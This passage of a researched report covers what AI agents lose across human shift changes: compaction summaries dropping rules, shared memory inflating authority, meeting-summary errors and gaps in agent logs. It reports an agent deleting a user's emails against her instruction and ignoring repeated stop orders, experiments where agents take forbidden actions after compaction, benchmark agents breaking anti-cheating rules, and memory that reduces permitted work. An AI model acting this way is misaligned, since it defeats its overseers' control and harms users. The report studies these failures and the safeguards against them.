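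Accounts from working teams mostly describe an agent handing its findings to a person within one shift. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that diagnosed a 2.33 a.m. alarm in under 14 minutes. Nearly 97 per cent of that agent's tool calls only read information. The on-call engineer read its report and typed a one-sentence decision, which no second engineer had to interpret later.

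Public reports of AI summaries or agents causing trouble across a shift change are also hard to find. Such failures may be rare, since many teams still don't let agents make risky changes. Companies also keep many incident reviews private, and the reviewers of Tom's rollback might blame him without comparing the briefing with Priya's note.

Google could test its AI handoff documents fairly easily. It has already run controlled comparisons of another AI tool, one that suggests likely causes of incidents to on-call engineers. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that this tool cut the average time to limit an incident's damage by 10 per cent. A similar trial could give AI handoff documents to a random half of incoming engineers, then ask both groups which actions were pending and what conditions each depended on.

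## Instructions lost when an AI agent summarizes its own history

In the invented payments outage, compaction could have kept Priya's approval of the rollback and dropped her condition. Something similar may have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini at her home and took instructions through WhatsApp. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old email from some of her accounts when she told it to look at another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to".

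The agent started deleting email anyway. Willison (2026) describes screenshots the user posted, in which she asks the agent at 6 p.m. what it is doing, then tells it three times in the next three minutes to stop. It continued until she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes.

Yue said that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which replaces an agent's history with a shorter summary, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She called trusting it with her real inbox a "rookie mistake".

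Her explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have confirmed it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, and wondered whether she had missed one. Landymore, in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes the agent's reply when she asked whether it remembered her instruction: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is only weak evidence against her explanation, because her question may have reminded the model of the instruction. But a lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she sent new messages telling it to stop.

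Accounts of the damage differ too. The agent told Yue it had trashed and archived "hundreds of emails", and TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deletions. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, also gives hundreds. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. The researcher Kate Crawford told a technology conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. That is probably an exaggeration, since one of the agent's commands spared recent messages and those on a list to keep.

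Crawford also criticised what she called "accountability laundering", in which companies blame an algorithm for their failures (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Yue did not blame the agent, and there was little room for an accountability gap because she had set the rule, watched the agent and owned the email. She realised within minutes that something was wrong because she knew she hadn't approved any deletions. A colleague who had taken over the agent at 5.55 might have assumed that Yue had approved them.

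### Repeating the incident in 100 sessions

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Penn State University and IBM modeled an experiment on the incident. They filled a test inbox with 460 emails, most of them from a public collection of messages from the energy company Enron. They told an agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until the user said so. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in 2025 that was well behind the leading models of late 2026.

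The agent had a working delete tool, and only the instruction stopped the agent from using it. Compaction began when the history passed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The researchers ran the task up to that point 20 times, then continued each run from its summary with five different scripted messages, such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a deletion.

| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
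|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions and dropped it in the other 75. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 sessions with it (8 per cent).

That comparison is less precise than it looks because five sessions shared each summary. The 25 sessions with the rule came from only five summaries, which may have differed from the others in other ways. The effect of restating the rule is stronger evidence, because the sessions compared began from the same summaries and mailbox and differed only in whether the first new message repeated the rule.

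Even without the rule, the agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions, so a supervisor can't conclude from an hour of good behavior that an agent still has its instructions. Having the rule also didn't guarantee that the agent would follow it. In one session with the restated rule, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and went on to delete eight emails.

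A summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional and spam email, and the agent deleted ten messages. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 35 failed runs by agents in a different set of tests. In 29 of them, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific line of the summary. According to the paper, after its history is summarized, an agent can't tell which lines of the summary record something that happened and which ones the summarizing model inferred.

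In one agent, Hermes, every summary carries a notice that it is background, not active instructions. This might stop the agent from carrying out a step invented in the summary, but it might also make the agent less likely to follow a genuine rule that the summary preserved.

### Which rules a summary tends to drop

Wang and colleagues then ran a much wider test. They wrote 15 rules, such as using metric units or showing the user a message before sending it, and inserted them one at a time into long histories of chats, tool use and online research. They tested most of the compaction methods on 750 cases each. On average, 17 per cent of the rules survived compaction.

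Results varied widely around the average. GPT-5.4-mini, the newest OpenAI model among the summarizers, kept 98 per cent of the rules in its best setting and 6.7 per cent in its worst. Because the rules were artificial and many of the histories were separate conversations joined together, the researchers also collected 126 real instructions that people had given in software projects, along with the work of the coding agents that received them. No method kept more than 28.6 per cent of these instructions.

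Rules were more likely to survive summarization if they came near the end of a history. With one of the stronger methods, on histories of tool use, 36 per cent of rules survived when the user gave them at the start, 57 per cent when they came in the middle and 80 per cent when they came last. Rules also survived more often in shorter histories. Calling a rule important raised its survival rate from 24 to 38 per cent with the same method. Repeating a rule also helped, though the benefit levelled off.

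If the same pattern holds at work, an agent is most likely to lose an instruction that somebody gives at the start of a long shift and doesn't mention again.

### How good results can hide a missing rule

An agent that has lost a rule may still do its main job well. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, a study from Tübingen, Germany, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on jobs that take hours, including replicating research papers and rebuilding software from scratch. They varied how full the context window could get before compaction began. GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest setting and two at the highest.

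When compaction was more frequent, the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, but the older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at replicating papers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both have context windows of about a million tokens, while GPT-5.3-Codex has a smaller one. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely filled enough of its window to trigger compaction.

The software-building task came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. These appeared once, in the first message. On average, the first summary in a run left out about one of the three, and the tenth left out about two. Each summary drew on the one before, so an omitted rule was unlikely to return. Rules were lost even though the instructions for writing the summary covered any constraints "that should persist".

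| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

A language model judged which rules each summary contained. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand. In most of the disagreements, the model had counted a rule as present and the researcher hadn't, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

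The cheating in these tests began before the first compaction, so missing rules did not explain it. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule may sometimes lead to its omission, since an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in a summary. Their study is good evidence that rules disappear, but not that their loss made the agents misbehave.

The researchers also looked at 44 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. They identified 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction and checked which ones the next summary kept:

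- Descriptions of features to build: 6.2 per cent lost.
- Instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases: 35.9 per cent lost.
- Limits on what the agent could do or touch: 36.8 per cent lost.

Overall, the summaries kept 81 per cent of the constraints, far more than in Wang and colleagues' tests. This may be because newer models write better summaries, and because the largest category was feature descriptions, which were rarely lost. But the instructions a supervisor would use to keep an agent from causing problems were about six times as likely to be lost as feature descriptions.

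Salle and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can recover most of what it needs by reading its own files. If a summary omits that half the program is finished, the agent can open the folder and find the code. But it can't recover a rule against using the internet this way, because that rule existed only in the conversation. They also suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition.

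A test that scores only the finished program will therefore not detect that the agent lost an instruction, and an engineer who judges the agent by its progress might not notice either. An agent that has lost the rule against using the internet might even finish sooner.

### The model that writes the summary

A company might use a cheaper model to write summaries than to act on them. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how much the choice of summarizing model affects whether agents obey rules.

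Chen first gave seven models nine tasks. In each task, the agent received a rule, did some other work, and was then asked to do something the rule forbade. For example, a company might forbid emailing outsiders, and the user would later ask the agent to email a contract to an outside lawyer. Software checked the agent's actions, such as which address it emailed. While the rule was in view, the agents never broke it in 189 attempts. After one compaction, they broke it 30 per cent of the time.

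The loss mattered most for rules specific to the organisation, such as a spending limit or a required language for email. Violations of these rules rose from 0 to 50 per cent. Violations involving dangerous actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 percentage points. A supervisor's instructions for a particular night are likely to resemble the organisation-specific rules, because no model could learn them in training.

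Shortening the summary also increased violations, which rose from 7 to 28 per cent when Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15. The main tests used a tight limit, so a looser one might produce fewer violations than those tests found.

To separate the two roles, Chen then had each of three models act on its own summaries and on those written by the other two. Each cell shows the percentage of 15 attempts in which the agent broke an organisation's rule.

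| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

None of the three agents broke the rules often when they used GLM's summaries, but GLM itself broke them in about half of its attempts when it used DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that violations depend on the model that writes the summary, not the one that acts. That is mostly right, but the acting model made some difference, since Claude broke far fewer rules than DeepSeek when both used DeepSeek's summaries.

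In a separate check, GLM broke the rule in 60 per cent of attempts when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was added back to the same summary. This is the clearest evidence in the three studies that the missing rule causes the violations, because nothing else in the summary changed.

GLM's good record also depended on the software around it. With a ready-made summarizing tool from the LangMem library, it broke the rules in 14 of 20 attempts.

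A company could test its acting model thoroughly, find that it obeys every rule, and then invalidate that result by changing a setting for summaries. The engineers who supervise the agent may not know which model writes the summaries. Whoever chose that model could measure the problem in advance by putting a few rules in the agent's history and counting how many remain in the summary.

### Storing rules outside the summary

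Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the user's rules in a separate list:

1. A small language model reads each message from the user.
2. If the message contains an instruction meant to last beyond the current task, the software adds it to the list.
3. Whenever compaction happens, the software attaches the list to the new summary.

The list kept between 90 and 95 per cent of the rules, depending on the kind of history. With the list attached, a model answering multiple-choice questions chose the response that obeyed the rule 93 to 96 per cent of the time. Rules about actions, such as waiting for approval before sending a message, were captured least often, at 88 per cent.

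Wang and colleagues did not try the list in their inbox test. The closest thing they tried was restating the rule after compaction, and the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. The list would probably have prevented many of the deletions, but not all.

Chen had better results with a similar method that restores a rule's exact wording after every compaction. When no one was trying to trick the agents, violations fell to zero across all seven models. In a separate test with three of the models, the agents also completed 99 per cent of permitted actions, so they had not simply become reluctant to act. The method may not work for an understanding between colleagues, because it needs a rule that software can extract and quote.

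Some products already store rules separately, with mixed results. In *CRITICAL*, a spring 2026 thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a user complained that the agent stopped following rules after compaction. A reply explained that the rules survive compaction because Cursor keeps them outside the part of the conversation it summarizes, but acknowledged that poor adherence afterwards was a known issue.

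The placement of a rule also matters. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software exempted from compaction. When the user gave the same rule during the conversation, violations rose by 50 percentage points. Even if a company keeps its permanent policies in the system message, an engineer who thinks of a precaution during a night shift will probably type it into the chat.

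A separate list could omit some of the most important instructions at a handoff. Wang and colleagues designed theirs to leave out anything that applies only to the current task, so that it wouldn't fill up with ordinary requests. Priya's condition concerned only the rollback, so the small model might well omit it.

The opposite problem is a rule that outlives its purpose. The method, as described, adds rules to the list but has no step for removing them. If Priya had told the agent to check with her before every restart, it might still be waiting for her answer after she had gone to bed. A list that several people rely on should record who set each rule and when it expires.

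After the inbox incident, Yue's agent told her that it had saved a hard rule to memory requiring it to show its plan and get approval before acting. This is much the same remedy, except that the agent wrote the rule itself. Yue would have to open the memory file to know whether the agent had saved the rule, and the rule would work only if the software loaded it at the right time.

### Taking over an agent with a missing rule

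None of these studies involved a change of human supervisor. In the experiments, a script continued the session or the agent worked alone, and Salle and colleagues' analysis of real sessions didn't examine handoffs. Any conclusion about shift changes is therefore an inference, but it seems fairly safe because a handoff removes the protection Yue had, a supervisor who knew what the agent was not supposed to do.

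Suppose an engineer, Lena, sets an agent to clear old files from a company's servers overnight. She tells it to leave one customer's folder alone because the company's lawyers need it. At three in the morning, the agent summarizes its history, and the summary omits that instruction but keeps the list of servers still to clear. Omar takes over at seven and sees that the work is going well, but at nine the agent deletes the folder.

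Omar was supervising the agent, so he will have to explain the deletion. Lena could have prevented it by mentioning the folder to Omar, but she had already told the agent and may have thought that was enough. An engineer handing over work only to another person knows that anything unsaid may be lost, but when an agent keeps working through the shift change, it can seem that the instruction is still in place.

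Omar could ask the agent which rules it is following, but it would answer from its summary, and the answer would look complete to him. Lena would notice at once that the answer left out the folder, so the question is much more useful if they ask it together before she leaves.

Reading the old messages could also mislead Omar, because a chat window may still display an instruction that compaction has removed from the model's context. Yue's WhatsApp conversation presumably did. If Omar scrolled up and found Lena's message about the folder, he might reasonably conclude that the agent was still following it. With OpenAI's encrypted form of compaction, he couldn't check by reading the summary.

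The safest simple habit would be for Lena to keep her own list of rules and for Omar to resend it to the agent when he takes over. Restating the rule more than halved the number of sessions with deletions in the inbox test, and recent instructions are more likely to survive the next compaction. Resending the list would also make Omar read the rules, which he needs to do if he is going to answer for the agent's work.

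Researchers could test this fairly easily by having one person give the instructions in Wang and colleagues' inbox, bringing in a second person after compaction, and counting how many deletions the second person stops. Half of the newcomers could receive the first person's list of rules, and the other half only the agent's summary.

A company shouldn't rely on the agent's instructions to prevent actions that would be hard to undo. The harness, the ordinary program code around the model, can block the deletion of a folder regardless of what is in the summary. Wang and colleagues' agent could delete email only because its tools had no such block. Lena could have removed the agent's access to the folder in a minute, if she had permission to change it. She would still have needed to tell Omar, because someone has to know why the block is there and who can lift it when the lawyers no longer need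 the files.

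## Distributed teams: written handovers and shared agent memory

When colleagues work ten or twelve time zones apart, the person who knows the answer is often asleep when someone needs it. A developer in Auckland who can't understand a note from Lisbon has to wait most of a working day for a reply, wake the colleague, or guess. Distributed teams therefore depend heavily on what the outgoing worker wrote down, and increasingly on the memory of shared AI agents.

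### Finding where the last team stopped

Some software companies have tried to finish projects sooner by passing the work to another site at the end of every day, so that somebody is always working on it. This applies the follow-the-sun rota of on-call engineers to ordinary development. *Follow the sun software development* (Carmel, Dubinsky and Espinosa, 2009) describes the practice as rare and often misunderstood. *An Initial Framework for Researching Follow the Sun Software* reports that IBM, Infosys and other companies tried it and gave up because it was so difficult.

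In a 2012 experiment described in *FTSProc*, Hess and Audy gave two teams of four people the same 12 programming tasks, such as calculating a factorial or the volume of a sphere. Each team split into two groups, representing offices on opposite sides of the world, which took turns working 20-minute shifts.

One team organised its handoffs however it liked. The other received automated tests for the tasks and, at the end of each shift, recorded on a form what the group had done, how the work should continue, what was blocking it and which tests the code now passed.

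The team with the form and tests completed all 12 tasks correctly, with 13 minutes of the fourth shift to spare. The other team used all four shifts and completed four tasks correctly, leaving eight partly done. Its members lost time reading the previous group's code to work out where to resume. But they also had to write their own tests, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the form from that of the tests. With only one team in each condition, differences in skill could also explain some of the gap.

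All four members of the team without a form said they could not immediately see how to continue at the start of a shift, yet three of them thought the handoffs had gone appropriately. People may blame a slow start on the difficulty of the work rather than on the handoff.

Poor handovers can also cause people to repeat work. Bishop and colleagues cite case studies of shift work in which companies without a handover sheet lost productivity this way. One chief executive complained that employees "keep solving the problems over and over again".

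None of these studies involved AI. A language model could probably fill in most of Hess and Audy's form from the day's code changes and test results. It would have less information about how the work should continue, because the developer may not have written that down.

### A game set on a hospital ward

Bishop and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure what a system log and a worker's own report each contribute to a handoff. They had 13 students play a computer game with a map loosely based on a hospital floor. Five patients waited in separate rooms. Each needed an item from one of two storerooms, and then a piece of information from a particular person elsewhere on the map.

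Players had ten minutes, with a two-minute memory puzzle halfway through to disrupt their concentration. Nobody could finish in that time. The players then had five minutes to write a report for a successor who had never seen the game.

The game logged each room a player entered, each conversation they started and each item they picked up or delivered, but not what anyone said. Only the player knew what a patient had asked for, and they had to remember it. Office software often leaves out similar information. For example, a calendar may show that two people had a call but not what they decided.

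### How the pipeline combines a log and a worker's report

The researchers' software turned each log and player's report into a single handoff report:

1. Ordinary code converts the log into simple facts. A language model rewrites the player's report as short standard sentences, such as "Oliver is in room 2", and code converts those into facts as well.
2. The software works out which facts concern the same person or object, using a model to interpret vague phrases such as "someone to the north".
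3. It marks each fact from the player as confirmed by the log, found only in the player's report, or in conflict with the log. When two facts conflict, it keeps both and flags the disagreement.
4. It removes facts that later events have overtaken. Once Lily has received her medicine, the software deletes the fact that she needs it.
5. It arranges the remaining facts by room, and a language model writes the report from them.

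The fourth step requires someone to write rules for each kind of work. A software team might have a rule that "fixed" cancels "broken", but it would then need another rule for bugs that come back. A bad rule could delete an unfinished task, and the incoming worker would have no reason to look for it.

### What the next player would have saved

For each of the 13 unfinished games, the researchers compared five reports. They knew the true state of every game, so they could estimate how much searching each correct fact would save the next player and how much each false one would waste. Each score in the table is the searching still left plus three times the estimated waste, so lower is better.

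| Report | Written from | Total cost (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own report | Memory | 1,151 |
| Direct summary by a language model | Log and player's report | 773 |
| Short pipeline report | Log and player's report | 370 |
| Exhaustive pipeline report | Log and player's report | 361 |
| Log-only pipeline report | Log | 275 |

The separate figures for usefulness and misinformation are more informative. The short pipeline report saved the next player a median of 549 units of searching, compared with 159 for the player's own report. The pipeline report's misinformation score was 46, compared with 136 for the player's own report and 180 for the direct summary.

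The direct summary saved about as much searching as the short pipeline report, but its weakness was false statements. The model repeated the players' mistakes and added claims found in neither source. Most of the remaining errors in the pipeline's reports also came from players misremembering a name or a room, and the software could not correct these when the log had no information about them.

The log-only report has the lowest total because it contained almost no misinformation, but it saved less searching than the short report that used both sources. Its lead also depends on giving misinformation triple weight. Bishop and colleagues chose that weight by hand and draw no conclusions from the total. At work, the right weight would depend on the error, since a wrong room number wastes a minute but a wrong dose could kill someone.

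All these reports came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model. When the researchers tried GPT-5.6-terra in July 2026, the direct summary had a slightly lower total cost than the short pipeline report (203 versus 233) and did not contain more misinformation. The newer model could compare the two sources without help. The paper's discussion still treats this as an open question, but its results show that, in this game, the pipeline no longer made the reports more accurate.

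The pipeline still has the advantage of keeping a list of facts, sources and conflicts that someone can inspect later. But the finished reports, like direct summaries, gave no sources, so the incoming worker would not have seen that list. A worker on another continent needs to know where a doubtful statement came from to decide whether to wake a colleague about it.

Nobody took over the games, so the scores only estimate what a successor could save by using every correct fact. The researchers deliberately kept dialogue out of the log, which may exaggerate how much a worker's report adds in offices that record more. They could also assume that the log was always right, which few workplaces can do.

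### What people wrote that no log held

On average, 56 per cent of the clauses in a player's report described the current state of the game, such as where a patient was. Another 35 per cent passed on what the player had learned, including advice, priorities and warnings. One player told their successor to "Focus on one patient at a time". Others explained that most patients wanted someone to deliver a message and return with the reply. The amount of advice ranged from none to 66 per cent of a report.

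Reports earned no points for advice, and the pipeline mostly left it out. The highest-scoring reports may therefore have lacked what a successor would have valued most. The AI discharge summary sent to the rehabilitation clinician had a similar gap, since it listed the drugs but not the reasons for them. However, the players were all new to the game, and experienced colleagues might need less advice from one another.

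Bishop and colleagues propose a two-part report, with checked facts first and then the worker's own advice, marked as unverified. This would suit distributed teams well if the software kept the worker's exact words. If a summary turned the warning "Don't restart the import, it corrupted the data last time" into "Import not restarted", it would look like a forgotten task.

### How a colleague's guess becomes a team decision

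A shared agent's memory may have neither the author nor the date that a handover report usually has, and it can mix notes from many people's conversations.

In this invented case, Ines is in Lisbon, moving a company's billing records to a new system. Before she logs off, she tells the team's agent, "We can probably delete the old Brazilian invoices after the move, but that's Ravi's call." The agent saves a note: "Old Brazilian invoices can be deleted after the move." Daniel, in Auckland, finishes the move while Ines is asleep and asks the agent what is left to do. The agent lists deleting the invoices, so he deletes them. Ravi, who knows the company has to keep them for the tax authorities, finds out the next day.

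Daniel will have to explain the deletion, although nothing he read suggested that the question was still open. The note left out only the word "probably" and the name of Ravi, who had the authority to decide. Nobody asked Ravi, and Ines could have stopped Daniel with one message if she had been awake.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure authority collapse. A stored memory keeps a claim but loses the limits on how anyone may use it, so the claim appears to carry more authority than its source had. The claim can still be true. Ines may have been right that nobody would ever open the invoices.

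The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations from customer-service records for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. In one conversation of each pair, the customer stated a fact, preference or decision directly. In the other, the same claim came from a source with no authority over the matter, such as a third party's report or the AI assistant's suggestion, and the customer never adopted it. A language model then wrote memories of both conversations.

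The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from existing memory software. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The other combination avoided it only because it stored none of the unauthorised claims.

On average, the software left out 74.0 per cent of the unauthorised claims, stored 8.2 per cent with their limits intact, and stored 17.8 per cent with more authority than they deserved. About two-thirds of the unauthorised claims it stored had therefore lost their limits.

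### Labels that keep the limits attached

Zhan and colleagues then gave each model a memory and a later task, such as updating a customer's profile. They counted how often each model took the action the memory suggested, both when the customer had authorised it and when nobody had.

| What the agent saw | Acted without authority | Acted with authority |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
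| The claim and a general warning about unreliable memories | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim and a description of its source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, its source and an authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Agents that saw only the claim acted about equally often whether or not anyone had authorised the action. The general warning roughly halved both rates, making the agents more cautious but no better at telling the two cases apart. A note that says only "AI-generated, may contain errors" could have the same effect on people, although this experiment did not test that. A separate label stating what the claim could authorise worked much better than a sentence about its source.

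For the table, the researchers supplied the correct labels. In a final test, software assigned them by tracing each memory back to the message that supported it. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases (16.9 per cent) to none, and the agent completed 140 authorised tasks instead of 139. It failed most of the other authorised tasks with or without labels, often because the memory it needed had never been stored.

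The results are impressive, but every conversation had a single customer, so applying them to teams is an inference. The labels also depended on whether a claim came from the user, the assistant or a software tool. Ines is a user of her team's agent, so this rule would probably have marked her guess as authorised. A team would need labels based on who may decide what, and somebody would have to update them whenever people changed jobs.

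*SAFE-Mem* (2026) describes a more detailed scheme in which each stored claim has a kind (such as a description or a permission), a scope, and a limit on what its source may establish. If the agent reads a permission in a document, for example, the software treats it only as a description. Under a similar rule, Ines's remark could remain in memory as a suggestion about the invoices but could not authorise a deletion.

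Teams could also check claims before they enter the shared memory. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), a language model is given a proposed claim, the documents behind it and what the team already believes. It then chooses to admit the claim, ask for better evidence, keep the claim private or abstain. The right choice for Ines's guess would have been to ask for better evidence, ideally from Ravi. The model replies with only the name of its choice, so a team that wanted to review these decisions later would also need it to record its reasons.

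Agents can create permissions out of their own records. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports a test that fed an agent's log lines back into its history over three rounds. The model that wrote the memories created 171 permissions that cited only the agent's own lines, compared with 4 when the added lines were neutral. In nearly all the resulting failures, the model had read a refusal, an order or a request for help from someone senior as permission.

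In that test, unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, while permitted work fell by 14.3 points. An incoming worker might therefore first notice the problem when an agent refuses to do something it did yesterday.

### Memories that used to be true

Suppose instead that Ravi sees Ines's remark in time and tells the agent that the invoices must stay. If the agent only ever adds notes, its memory now contains both instructions. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists this as a common failure of shared memory and points out that an agent retrieving both notes has no principled way to choose between them. It also describes memories with no record of who wrote them or when. A tamper-evident log might identify the author afterwards, but Daniel needs to know who it was before he deletes anything.

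Outdated notes can be worse than no notes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which memory stores that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Withdrawing the contradicted entries preserved accuracy. *MoM* (2026) reports fewer out-of-date answers on three benchmarks from a memory that tracks where each entry came from and whether it still holds.

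*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that before saving a new note, software should decide whether to add it, merge it with an old one, replace the old one, set the new note aside or reject it. In a team, whether one note should replace another also depends on authority. Ravi's instruction should replace Ines's guess even if she repeats the guess a day later, but a rule that always favors the newest note would let her repeated guess replace his instruction.

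Correcting the memory may still not be enough. By the time Ravi replies, the agent may have copied the line about the invoices into a project plan and a handover report, and another agent may have read it there. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that when someone retracts a contribution, the deletion must reach every copy derived from it, and that research on shared memory rarely tests whether it does. Ravi would reasonably think he had settled the matter, while Daniel could be working from an uncorrected copy.

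### Meeting summaries for people who were asleep

Teams spread around the world struggle to find a meeting time that suits everyone, so some members miss meetings and rely on an AI assistant to tell them what happened. Because they weren't there, they can't easily tell when the assistant attributes a promise to the wrong person or reports a discussion as a decision.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested how well AI assistants answer questions about meetings. The test used 20 transcripts of product design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions. One language model wrote questions that a participant might ask, and another compared the assistant's answers with the transcript. GPT-5.2-chat gave faulty answers to 5.2 per cent of the questions, GPT-4.1 to 10.1 per cent and GPT-4.1-mini to 15.3 per cent.

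About 40 per cent of the 1,049 faulty answers involved errors that matter for accountability:

- In 16.0 per cent, the assistant attributed a statement to the wrong person.
- In 13.4 per cent, it presented a tentative discussion as a firm decision.
- In 10.4 per cent, it invented an action item or added details such as an owner or a deadline.

GPT-5.2-chat gave about half as many faulty answers as GPT-4.1 (177 compared with 349), but a similar number of them involved invented or embellished action items (about 28 compared with 29, based on the published percentages).

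These rates are probably higher than a team would see from day to day, because the software identified which kinds of question produced faulty answers and generated more questions of those kinds. On five of the transcripts, it found faults in 7.1 per cent of answers with this strategy and in 2.9 per cent without it. The study tested answers to questions, so the rates for written summaries may differ. Informal meetings caused more errors than parliamentary sessions, and project teams' meetings are usually informal.

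A second study, *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), looked at whether AI notes assign tasks to the right people. The researchers simulated 160 organisations and 2,126 meetings, so they knew who owned each task. They work at Otter.ai, which makes AI meeting software.

A system built on OpenAI's models scored 48.5 per cent for naming the right owner when given only the audio of a single meeting, and one built on Google's models scored 6.9 per cent. The scores rose to 69.0 and 63.0 per cent when the systems also had slides, emails and samples of each speaker's voice. Notes from earlier meetings alone hardly helped. The Google-based system's low first score may reflect difficulty matching voices to names, which the voice samples would have made easier.

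Even with all that context, the systems got the owner wrong for about a third of the tasks. The meetings were artificial, so the error rate in real meetings could be higher or lower. People shown short excerpts could tell the artificial transcripts from real ones only 56 per cent of the time, which suggests the artificial ones were fairly lifelike.

Neither study followed anyone who acted on a wrong answer. In a team that meets in person, a colleague would probably notice the wrong name beside a task and correct it. But if the notes from a Lisbon meeting wrongly assign Daniel a task, he may spend a day on it before his colleagues wake up. If they assign his task to Ines, he won't know it's his, and the people in Lisbon will assume he is doing it.

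Attendees could check the names and decisions before logging off, while they still remember what they agreed. A task for someone absent should stay with a person in the meeting until the absent colleague has read and accepted it.

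## Agent logs: reconstructing who knew, approved and did what

After Tom's rollback in the invented payments outage, an investigator would want to know whether Priya realised that the old version might not read the day's payments, what Tom's AI briefing contained, whether he opened her full notes, and who had approved the rollback and on what terms. Conventional agent logs, as Shah and Kathrotia describe them, record the prompts sent to the model and its calls to software tools. From these, the investigator could answer some of the questions well and others hardly at all.

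| Investigator's question | What a log of prompts and tool calls offers |
|---|---|
| What did the outgoing worker know? | Only what they typed to the agent |
| What did the summary contain? | The model's text, though perhaps not the version on the reader's screen |
| Which records did the model receive? | A full answer, if the log keeps whole prompts |
| What did the incoming worker open? | Nothing, unless they opened it through the agent |
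| Who approved the action, and on what conditions? | An answer only if the approval passed through the agent |
| What did the agent do? | A full answer for actions taken with its tools |

The log of Tom's rollback would contain his order and the command that followed, but nothing connecting that command to Priya's condition, which is in the incident notes. A reader could therefore mistake the log for a complete explanation. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of structured logs, which keep events in order but often leave it unclear which piece of information supported or influenced a later step.

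*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a tool history that shows an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract the message. Developers keep such histories mainly to reproduce failures and score tasks, so a history with everything a programmer needs can still be of little use to the person whose account the agent changed.

Other systems can fill some of the gaps. A hospital's record system may log who opened which page, and the Taipei hospitals keep both the draft and the final version of each nursing report. Logs don't contain what a worker knew but never wrote down, so the investigator has to ask the worker, preferably soon after the event.

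### Records with no approvals and no times

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could enforce rules about an agent's history, such as "delete nothing without an earlier approval". They replayed recordings that other researchers had published from three sets of safety and security tests, rather than running agents themselves.

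The recordings were poorly suited to such rules. Explicit approvals appeared in none of 6,899 runs from one set, 6 of 483 from another and 2 of 571 from the third. The recordings showed the order of events but had no real timestamps. Without approvals, the software could not tell a permitted deletion from a forbidden one, so it flagged almost every action of a risky type. On the largest set, it caught 70.1 per cent of successful attacks but also flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs.

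Better record-keeping would not have supplied the missing approvals in that set, because the simulated user gives one instruction and never speaks again, so cannot approve what the agent proposes. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recordings of agents serving airline and shop customers under rules that require confirmation before any change. In 52.5 per cent of them, the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything.

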